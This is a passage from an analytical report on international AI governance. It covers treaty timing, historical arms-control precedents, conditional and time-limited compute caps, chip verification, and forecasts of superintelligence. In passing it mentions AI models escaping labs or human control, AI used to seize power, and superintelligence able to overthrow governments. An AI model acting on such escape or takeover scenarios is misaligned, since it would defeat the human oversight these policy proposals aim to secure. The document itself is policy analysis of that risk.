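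Ripening goes further by trying to change what the parties believe. If they are already in a painful deadlock, a mediator can persuade their leaders to recognise it. If they aren't, a powerful outsider may create one, as NATO did when it bombed Serb forces in Bosnia in 1995. No outsider could do that to the United States and China. They could do it to each other through sabotage, but Zartman warns that intensifying a conflict until it hurts is close to brinkmanship. With AI, it might take the very catastrophe that an agreement is meant to prevent to convince both leaders.

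Persuasion is safer. American and Chinese scientists could test the same models together and show both governments whether anyone can control them. If the models escaped in both countries' laboratories, leaders would find it harder to blame the other side or assume that their own companies would do better.

Negotiators could also try to make an agreement attractive without waiting for a stalemate. For instance, the United States could sell China advanced chips for data centres that inspectors monitor. China would get computing power it cannot yet produce, and American officials would know where the chips were and how Chinese developers used them. Zartman lists only a few cases of this approach, which is a reason for caution, and in November 2026 Washington was further restricting China's access to chips. But unlike sabotage, the offer would not require either country to hurt the other first.

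## Do early treaty campaigns build momentum or use up political capital?

Officials can prepare inspection rules quietly, but campaigners for a treaty have to ask for it in public, often years before governments are interested. Even a failed campaign may make the next attempt easier. But campaigning may also use up political capital, the limited attention, credibility and goodwill that advocates and leaders draw on when they press for something.

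### How a failed campaign can help the next one

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread between countries. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, others join because they don't want to look backward, and eventually officials follow the norm out of habit. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which today would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members. If a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain countries, campaigners need those countries to adopt it too.

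Very small differences in governments' willingness to act can decide whether a norm spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose that one of ten governments will sign a treaty whatever the others do, another will sign once one has, another once two have, and so on. All ten sign. But if the government waiting for one signature waits for two instead, only the first signs. A campaign that seems to have failed may therefore have needed only one more government to succeed.

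Governments can also build up to strict rules through a framework convention, in which they agree on a goal and leave the binding duties to later agreements called protocols. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 on the ozone layer did not require anyone to cut CFCs. But governments at the conference agreed to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol by 1987, and they adopted one in Montreal that year. A 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America led six years later to a protocol that required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions. The climate convention took the same approach but has had weaker results.

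Early work can train experts as well as diplomats. In 1976 an international group of seismologists began working out how to detect secret nuclear tests from ground vibrations. They ran worldwide trials while governments made little progress on a complete test ban. When serious negotiations began in 1994, diplomats had a tested design for the monitoring network, and they finished the treaty in under three years. The treaty has not entered into force because the United States and several other necessary countries have not ratified it. The network operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

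*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied this reasoning to AI before most governments had an AI policy. It recommended starting informal cooperation as early as possible, because once states had developed different policies, they would find it politically damaging to withdraw them.

### How it can hurt the next one

People may stop listening to warnings if earlier ones seemed false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. An AI campaigner who predicts a disaster that does not come could lose listeners in the same way.

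A campaign can also turn a shared worry into a partisan one. In autumn 1997, President Clinton promoted action on global warming ahead of the Kyoto talks. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after this campaign for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). They found that overall opinion barely changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

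Weak rules may reduce support for strong ones. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild policy that automatically enrolled households in green energy plans. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If that carries over to AI, people are less likely to see a hotline as a substitute for a training limit when leaders are honest about how little the hotline does.

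Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that because AI is developing so quickly, governments keep changing their minds about what it is for and why it matters, and each time they may reopen whatever their negotiators have agreed. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical consumer law. When AI became a major political issue, heads of government took over from the specialists who had made the early compromises, and the law almost failed. Leicht therefore expects useful agreements to come as narrow reactions to events, and would rather people prepare for those than promote a grand treaty.

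But the AI Act still passed. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing draft. Some of the specialists' compromises on that draft were wasted, but legislators would probably have taken longer if they had started from scratch.

### What did Schaake mean by "premature"?

Schaake (2023), a Stanford researcher and former member of the European Parliament, published *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2023, seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. She objected that governments were designing international agencies before writing any laws for those agencies to enforce. Despite the essay's title, she did not advise them to wait until the risks were clearer.

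Leaders at the time were calling for an "IAEA for AI" and an "IPCC for AI". Schaake pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but could monitor weapons programmes effectively only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. An AI version of the IPCC would summarise research without leading to a treaty. She suspected that some companies supported such bodies because non-binding promises let them govern themselves.

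Schaake wanted effective national laws and international agreement on what the rules should contain. Companies would have to disclose when people were dealing with AI, states would put certain targets off limits for AI weapons and cyberattacks, and data centres would report their electricity and water use under one global standard. She thought rivals could start by agreeing on something narrow, such as military AI, and that democracies should go first if the rivals could not agree.

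Her warning about institutions has held up well. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI that cannot recommend policy, and the United States and China have a channel for incidents that they have not defined. The two countries also found some common ground on military AI, as she thought they might, but without the technical means to check compliance that she considered essential.

Her hopes for national law have been partly met. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* lists the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the places that passed AI laws in the previous three years. But the US Congress, which she thought could lead by example, was still arguing over rival bills in October 2026. Leicht reports that Washington has attacked the European law and had some success in holding it back, so that law has not become the template she expected.

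The IAEA's history also offers some support for creating an agency early. By 1970 it had spent 13 years hiring staff and developing inspection rules, so the governments that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to an existing agency. An AI agency with nothing to enforce could use its first years to do the same, though governments might point to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

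Others who consider a global system premature have different reasons. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for keeping today's many separate efforts rather than creating a central body, because the problems are so varied and new. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic governance, designed so that other countries could adopt it if a "narrow window" opened. Starting at home works better for testing standards than for a training limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so states will probably need one another's help to verify compliance. A country can practise inspections on its own data centres, but it would still not know what is happening in its rival's.

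### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the UN with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

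The Baruch Plan's failure probably did not cause the arms race. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The failure may have made later talks harder, since each side got used to making disarmament proposals mainly to embarrass the other. Some of the technical thinking survived. American officials and scientists preparing the plan had studied how an outside body could track uranium and reactors, and the IAEA later did a much more modest version of that tracking.

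These judgements are easier to test than most claims about momentum because historians can check the archives, including Soviet records. The early effort helped if the people who drafted the IAEA's rules worked from the 1946 studies, and it did harm if the plan led Stalin to reject later offers he would otherwise have accepted. The evidence above suggests that the benefit was small and that the damage was limited, mostly because Stalin had already decided to build the bomb.

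The Baruch Plan's failure has not discouraged imitators. Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China. The coalition makes use of the coincidence that Trump was born on the day Baruch presented his plan.

### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments already had weak rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in May 1996 they strengthened them only slightly. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in 14 months to sign a complete ban. By May 1997 about 60 states supported the ban, which Finnemore and Sikkink identify as the tipping point, and 122 signed in December.

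The weak rules on mines agreed in 1996 did not prevent stronger ones from following. They may have helped, because the disappointing result convinced supporters of stronger rules that they would get nowhere in a forum where every government had a veto. Activists then used the same approach to win a ban on cluster bombs in 2008 and a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017. Many of the same organisations and diplomats took part, which is fairly direct evidence of momentum. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so the approach has worked much better for getting signatures than for disarming the countries that have the weapons.

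An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. A limit on AI training would hardly reduce the danger without the United States and China, whereas a country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whether or not the United States signs the mine ban treaty.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have already faced this problem. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three for a resolution supporting further talks. Far more than a third of all states backed it, but in November 2026 opposition from Russia and the United States was enough to keep any promise of a binding agreement out of the conference's decision.

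The twelve years of talks have left a detailed draft and many officials who know the subject. They have also given opponents an easy answer to any proposal for a treaty elsewhere: talks are already under way. If supporters start separate negotiations, outsiders will be able to judge which effect was larger. The talks will have helped if negotiators reuse most of the UN draft, and hindered if governments decline to take part because the UN process runs until 2028.

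### From the pause letter to the UN

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act used the letter to call for an international summit. They wrote that they disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared its core message that AI needed serious political attention. Britain held a summit in November, though it had its own reasons and the letter may have made little difference.

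The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people in the United States how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT's release, two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | GPT-4, the pause letter and much more use of ChatGPT |
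| August 2024 | 51% | |
| June 2025 | 50% | |

Concern rose by 14 points in the period that included the letter, but many people also used ChatGPT for the first time in those months, so the surveys don't show how much of the rise was due to the letter. They are more useful for judging whether the letter damaged campaigners' credibility. If people had concluded that the warnings were false, concern should have fallen over the next two years, when no catastrophe happened, but it hardly changed. In 2025 Pew also found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned, so the public had not split by party as it did over Kyoto.

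The Future of Life Institute organised another statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. The poll was taken before the statement was published, so it suggests the campaign had potential supporters but can't show whether the statement changed public opinion.

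The statement also drew criticism from people who favour some regulation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the only way to enforce such a ban would be to create an official institution for building superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he thought giving governments with armies a monopoly on the technology would be "the worst possible way" to build it. His objection would apply to a ban that had to end in a joint government project, but not to a treaty that simply kept everyone from building superintelligence.

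*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for acting while AI still requires chips and data centres that governments can monitor. Miotti runs ControlAI, which lobbies legislators. By the campaign's own count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of extinction and called for binding limits. That is less than a tenth of the two parliaments' members, and neither country could bring about a training limit by itself. *Persuasion*, the magazine that published the essay, also ran a reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which objects that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Governments did ban nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had deployed them, but they could describe what they were banning.

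In September 2026 the calls came from more prominent people. Former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the agency that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, argued from the history of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases that governments can manage global risks (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Six days later, Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). By the end of the month, a group of heads of state had issued a joint call for control of frontier models.

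Campaigners may have influenced the language of these appeals. In September 2025 a group of scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A year later Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that the world needed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Chinese and Western scientists had used the phrase before the 2025 campaign, so Türk could have picked it up elsewhere. In early December 2026, weeks before the campaign's deadline, no such agreement was in sight.

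The timing of the September calls probably owes more to events than to campaigns. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) credits the escaped models and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with intensifying the debate. Miotti himself traces a Trump order on voluntary reviews of new models to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, not to petitions. Campaigners helped by supplying demands that leaders could repeat once they became worried, but they probably did not cause the worry.

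They were also dissatisfied with how leaders responded to those demands. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the speeches but asked for practical solutions. Four days later, his colleague Mark Brakel responded to the heads of state by urging pressure on companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

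### Did the campaigns cause a backlash?

Opponents of AI treaties have organised. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that American leadership in AI would do more for safety than treaties. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, warned that China would sign rules and evade them, leaving the United States at a disadvantage. Both arguments depend on the rivalry with China, which would exist without the campaigns. Blaming the campaigns for this opposition would require evidence that officials became more hostile after them for reasons unrelated to the rivalry or the change of president.

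Researchers could test this by showing a call for a treaty to a random half of a group of legislators' staff, then asking the whole group a month later about smaller measures such as incident reporting. If the staff who saw the call were less favourable than the rest, it would have used up goodwill. It would have helped if they found the smaller measures more reasonable by comparison with a treaty. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI treaties, so claims that the campaigns have made later agreements harder or easier to reach are mostly guesses.

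Misunderstanding may be a more immediate problem for early campaigns than hostility. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* imagines a supporter who keeps explaining that the pause would bind China too, while the opponent keeps attacking a US-only pause. The 2023 letter may have encouraged this confusion, since it asked laboratories to stop voluntarily and did not explain how anyone would stop a foreign rival. More recent proposals are clearer. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

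### Do advocates need a finished text?

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that governments mainly need a clear, shared goal and can settle the rules as they negotiate, so sceptics do not need to see what a treaty would say before discussing it. Countries began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what they wanted from it, and by this account ended up with a mixture of proposals and no real commitments. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, they agreed that they wanted to avoid a war, and over several decades worked out separate treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles.

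The essay's account of the Baruch Plan is a problem for this argument. By that account, Washington and Moscow had the same goal in 1946, but their disagreement about how to reach it held up any deal on proliferation for decades. Who disarms first can seem like a detail to a campaigner, but it may be the main concern of a government that fears its rival.

Several groups have written treaty texts anyway. Miotti helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The institute's drafters describe it as an illustration and admit that they are not experts in international law. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who leads the institute's treaty work with several colleagues, asks of any proposal whether it would prevent the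 danger and whether other countries could verify it. Negotiators need specific terms to answer those questions.

A draft also gives opponents something specific to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American technological lead, which is what Trump most wants to keep. They would introduce it in stages, so that a government could accept the early stages without committing to the rest. Leicht recommends going further and keeping short, separate proposals ready, written in the ordinary language of security or labour policy, so that leaders at a crisis meeting can adopt one without the others.

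The landmine ban is good evidence that a draft can save time once governments want a treaty. Austria circulated a text soon after Axworthy's invitation, and delegates in Oslo needed less than three weeks in September 1997 to negotiate the final version. The Baruch Plan failed over which country would stop first and what it would have to show its rival before the rival stopped too. A draft AI treaty could be as useful as Austria's if it dealt with that question.

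## When should governments and advocates push?

Campaigners with a draft treaty must still decide when to ask governments to sign it. A small model shows what that decision depends on. As before, it uses invented numbers and multiplies willingness by enforceability to get the chance of a working agreement.

### One attempt or two

Suppose a push for a training limit today has a 5 per cent chance of getting the necessary signatures, and the limit would then have an 80 per cent chance of holding. The chance of success is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. Some years later, worse incidents have raised the chance of getting the signatures to 40 per cent, but chips have spread and the chance of the limit holding has fallen to 30 per cent. The chance of success is now 0.40 × 0.3, or 12 per cent, so advocates who can try only once should wait.

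Waiting loses this advantage if enforceability falls to 10 per cent, because the later chance of success is then 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, the same as for an early push. If governments prepare in the meantime and keep enforceability at 60 per cent, the later chance is 0.24. Every ten percentage points of enforceability they preserve add 0.04 to the later chance, which equals the early push's entire chance of success.

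Advocates can usually try again after failing. If they push now, they would have a 4 per cent chance of success, and if that failed, they would still have a 12 per cent chance later. Their total chance of success would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.12, or about 15.5 per cent, which is better than the 12 per cent from waiting.

But an early failure might use up political capital. If it cuts later willingness by a fraction *d*, the total is 0.04 + 0.1152 × (1 − *d*). That equals 0.12 when 1 − *d* is 0.08 / 0.1152, or 0.694. Pushing twice therefore beats waiting unless the first failure cuts later willingness by more than about 31 per cent, from 40 per cent to below 28 per cent.

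| Change to the example | Success now | Success later, without an early push | Largest cut in later willingness at which pushing twice still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 12% | 31% |
| Willingness now is 1% | 0.8% | 12% | 6% |
| Willingness now is 10% | 8% | 12% | 64% |
| Preparation keeps later enforceability at 60% | 4% | 24% | 13% |
| Later enforceability falls to 10% | 4% | 4% | 100% |

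A clumsy campaign does more harm when governments have prepared well, because it spoils a better chance later. When to push also depends heavily on whether willingness today is 1 per cent or 10. Trump's statements suggest that it is low, but they don't show which figure is right.

Nobody knows the other inputs either. Enforceability today is a guess because no country has yet let a rival inspect its AI data centres. Later willingness depends on whether a crisis comes and what kind it is. Nobody has measured how a failed AI treaty campaign affects the next one. If it builds momentum instead of using up goodwill, *d* is negative and pushing early is always worthwhile. The model also treats a treaty that collapses as no worse than having no treaty, which probably makes early attempts look better than they are.

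### What each view advises

Pushing for binding limits now makes most sense for people who expect inspectors to lose track of chips soon, or who fear that a dangerous model will arrive before the next good opportunity. They should be willing to push even if success is unlikely and the attempt could do quite a lot of damage to later campaigns.

People who want to wait must believe that an early failure would do serious damage and that a later agreement would still be reasonably enforceable. The second belief is easier to defend if governments are working to make it true, so they have good reason to support preparation even if they oppose a treaty campaign.

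In the example, preparation doubles the later chance of success, and it also keeps options open for undecided governments. But leaders who felt sure they could stop AI development whenever they liked might put off doing so. If that halved their later willingness to act, from 40 to 20 per cent, the chance of success would be 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, the same as without preparation.

### What preparation would cost, and whom

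Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation and considers their present costs relatively small. That is more convincing for some of them than for others.

To track chips, governments would look for stockpiles at home and abroad and do more to stop smuggling. New chips could also help reveal their own location by responding to signals from servers around the world, with the delay showing roughly how far the chip is from each server. Scher and Thiergart point out that this relies on a secret key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Barnett wants chips that won't work unless their location is verified. Foreign buyers may not want to depend on such chips, particularly if they suspect that Washington controls the feature.

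Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power instead, which would bring the large cloud companies more customers. A hospital that wanted to keep patients' records on its own machines would lose that choice.

Keeping chip production concentrated means restricting exports of chipmaking machines, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspection later. Scher and Thiergart see a similar benefit in controls on chips themselves, since fewer governments would have to take part in verification. But under these controls, equipment makers and chip designers lose sales, Chinese developers pay more or do without, and countries that hoped to build their own chip industry stay dependent on others. Under the November chip rule, honest buyers in Malaysia or Brazil may also have to wait for a licence.

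The controls could also defeat their own purpose, because China has more reason to build a complete supply chain of its own if it cannot buy from abroad. Inspectors would then have more factories to watch. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. They disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, but by Patel's account they agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

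In the model, export controls raise enforceability and lower willingness. If they lift later enforceability from 30 to 40 per cent, they help only if later willingness falls by less than a quarter.

Concentration could also let a small group use AI to seize power. To prevent this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Barnett wants few places to inspect, which is compatible with this up to a point. Inspectors could cope with ten large sites in eight countries, but not with thousands of small ones.

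Fewer parties lose out from monitoring tools, and the main constraint is time. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately, but most other methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey need years of research. One of the quicker ones attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor can take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner declared, and an enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

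Inspectors could also re-run part of a company's declared work to check its records, but they would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart include such a data centre among the projects governments must start early. The research needs public money and chipmakers' cooperation, and much of it may fail, because rivals will rely only on tools that can withstand attack by a major government, but nobody has to give up a market or a model while it is under way.

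Reporting would also be a small burden on developers, who would have to tell their government what their models can do, what has gone wrong and how many chips they hold. This would take staff time, and developers would worry about leaks of trade secrets. The reports could be checked through independent audits and interviews with employees. The information would help a government decide when to act, though it might also convince the leading country that it can win.

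Diplomacy costs little money but can create risks. If the United States and China exchanged the locations of their main data centres, as Barnett suggests, each would give the other a list of targets for sabotage. The added danger is probably small for the largest sites, which satellites can find anyway, and greater for military ones.

Barnett's claim that the costs are small is therefore convincing for research, reporting and talks, but less so for controls on chips and equipment. A few countries and companies bear most of the cost of those controls, and one of those countries has to sign the treaty.

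Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to delay the need for a treaty. If strong export controls and security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law alone. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so it could not hold its own companies back for long.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

Governments that think a limit is premature might still sign a conditional agreement, in which they promise to stop if a particular danger appears but accept no restrictions until then.

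Shortly after the 2024 American election, *Time* published a proposal for a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. It builds on "if-then commitments", which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended in *Science* that year. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The essay quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Under such a treaty, governments would never have to halt training if LeCun is right, and they would not have to start negotiating from scratch if a breakthrough suddenly made dangerous AI possible.

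*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a fuller version. Developers would submit every model above a compute threshold to audits during training. National AI safety institutes such as UK AISI would carry out the most sensitive tests. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and inspectors would track chips. These checks would start immediately, so much of the preparation that Barnett recommends would happen under the treaty.

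Choosing the trigger is hard because tests of AI are still unreliable. UK AISI says its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous biology knowledge would probably not help a terrorist much, but one that does well may not either, since answering questions is easier than making a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses the work of Luca Righetti, who suggests starting from evidence that would persuade politicians. One hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI lets non-experts create a bioweapon.

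The alternative is to make developers prove safety. The essay in Time would allow further development if a company could show that its model's risk of escaping control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year (one in 50,000), a standard taken from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can draw on decades of records about pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing similar. Regulators who applied the standard strictly would probably have to refuse every developer.

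Governments would also have to trust each other's testers. An institute may get full access only to models built in its own country, so the United States and China would each depend on the other's institute to declare its own country's models dangerous. Each institute would face the most pressure to stay quiet when its country had just built a powerful model.

A trigger could instead measure how far AI has taken over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance that the critical period begins when, for example, AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. The aim is to keep governments from ignoring a long series of small steps. But this is hard to measure too. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic studying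 the question and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had set the trigger at twice the old speed, governments could now be arguing about whether progress had reached it.

Suppose a conditional treaty raises present willingness from 5 to 20 per cent, enforceability stays at 80 per cent, and the trigger has a 50 per cent chance of working in time. The treaty's chance of success is then 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, twice that of pushing for an immediate limit. If the trigger were 75 per cent reliable, the chance would rise to 0.12, the same as for waiting.

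### Agreements with a planned end

Other governments may fear being stuck with a limit after researchers have made AI safe, or after a country outside the agreement has started to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a cap on training compute that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which the parties would have to approve. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

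The plan reverses the order of the ozone negotiations, in which study came before limits. Finke would impose the limit first and later set the conditions for lifting it, because AI moves too fast for governments to study it before restraining it.

A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events made that necessary. Finke imagines an outside country that has just bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so the members would have time to respond. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

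Finke also compares other ways to end an agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify and common in past treaties, but AI may not be any safer when the date arrives. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final year preparing enormous training runs, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but experts might disagree about whether there had been enough. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A period without accidents under a cap is also weak evidence about what would happen without it.

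A treaty with a planned end can outlast one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002. None of the agreements Finke surveyed specified what would count as solving the problem, so an AI treaty with such a test would be new.

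A planned end to the limit could change the case for pushing early. If it raised present willingness from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of success now would be 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, the same as from waiting. If there were also a one-in-four chance that the members would let the limit lapse while they still needed it, the chance of success now would drop to 0.09.

Algorithmic progress would also make a cap on compute less and less effective if it stayed fixed for five years. Finke accepts that a cap would not pause progress, and focuses on when to raise it. Governments might have to lower it several times before raising it, or restrict research as well.

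### Forecasts as deadlines

Some problems are better left until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which is a poor use of effort if AI will soon do it much faster. Better AI might also help with treaties. Two countries could give their secrets to AI negotiators that work out a deal, report only the terms and erase everything else.

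But the paper also describes windows that close before such help arrives. Early rules can set lasting precedents. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Governments are now deciding how to treat autonomous weapons. The United States and China could also agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them, but it no longer faces that choice once it has won the race.

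Negotiations also take time. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole. If a training limit took as long, starting in December 2026, it would be ready in April 2029, after Trump's term ends.

Forecasters disagree about whether that would be soon enough. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an international agreement during the pause.

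Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

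The model can include these forecasts. Suppose that the later attempt would come at the start of 2029 and would be useless if AI had already surpassed every expert, and that an agreement reached now would take effect at once.

| Chance that the later attempt comes too late | Success by waiting | Success by waiting and preparing | Largest cut in later willingness at which pushing twice beats waiting, without preparation |
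|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 20%, Erdil's estimate | 9.6% | 19.2% | 39% |
| 50%, just below Kokotajlo's | 6% | 12% | 65% |
| 67% | 4% | 8% | 100% |

Even at 50 per cent, someone who could try only once would do better to wait than to push now, because willingness is low today. Shorter forecasts mainly strengthen the case for trying twice. They also make a push now less likely to work, since a treaty that takes 28 months to negotiate would miss the same deadline. People who believe the shortest forecasts should therefore ask for things leaders can do in weeks, such as ordering companies to pause or admitting inspectors to the largest data centres.

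Forecasts are poor deadlines for a campaign because they move so much. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in their group's scenario, *AI 2027*. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Three months later, METR's findings from Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up research by an amount that even the group's most aggressive August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

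The next surprise could be that AI advances more slowly than expected. Campaigners who told leaders that everything would be decided in 2027 would lose credibility, while those who gave a range of dates could keep campaigning. Governments can use the range to choose how to monitor AI. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, a monitoring device that takes two years to develop may come too late, and inspectors with cameras are the better choice. If Erdil's are right, there is time to develop the device and replace most of the chips now in use. A government that gives both forecasts some weight should send inspectors first and still fund the device.

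### Which agreements can wait?

Delay affects each kind of agreement differently, even within the same treaty.

| Agreement | Does delay help or hurt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and an incident channel | Hurts a little | Governments can set them up later, but officials will have had no practice when a crisis comes |
| Rules on human control of military AI | Hurts slowly | Armies can still sign, but faster operations leave less time for human judgment |
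| A shared record of chips and data centres | Hurts | Each year's untracked chips are hard to find afterwards |
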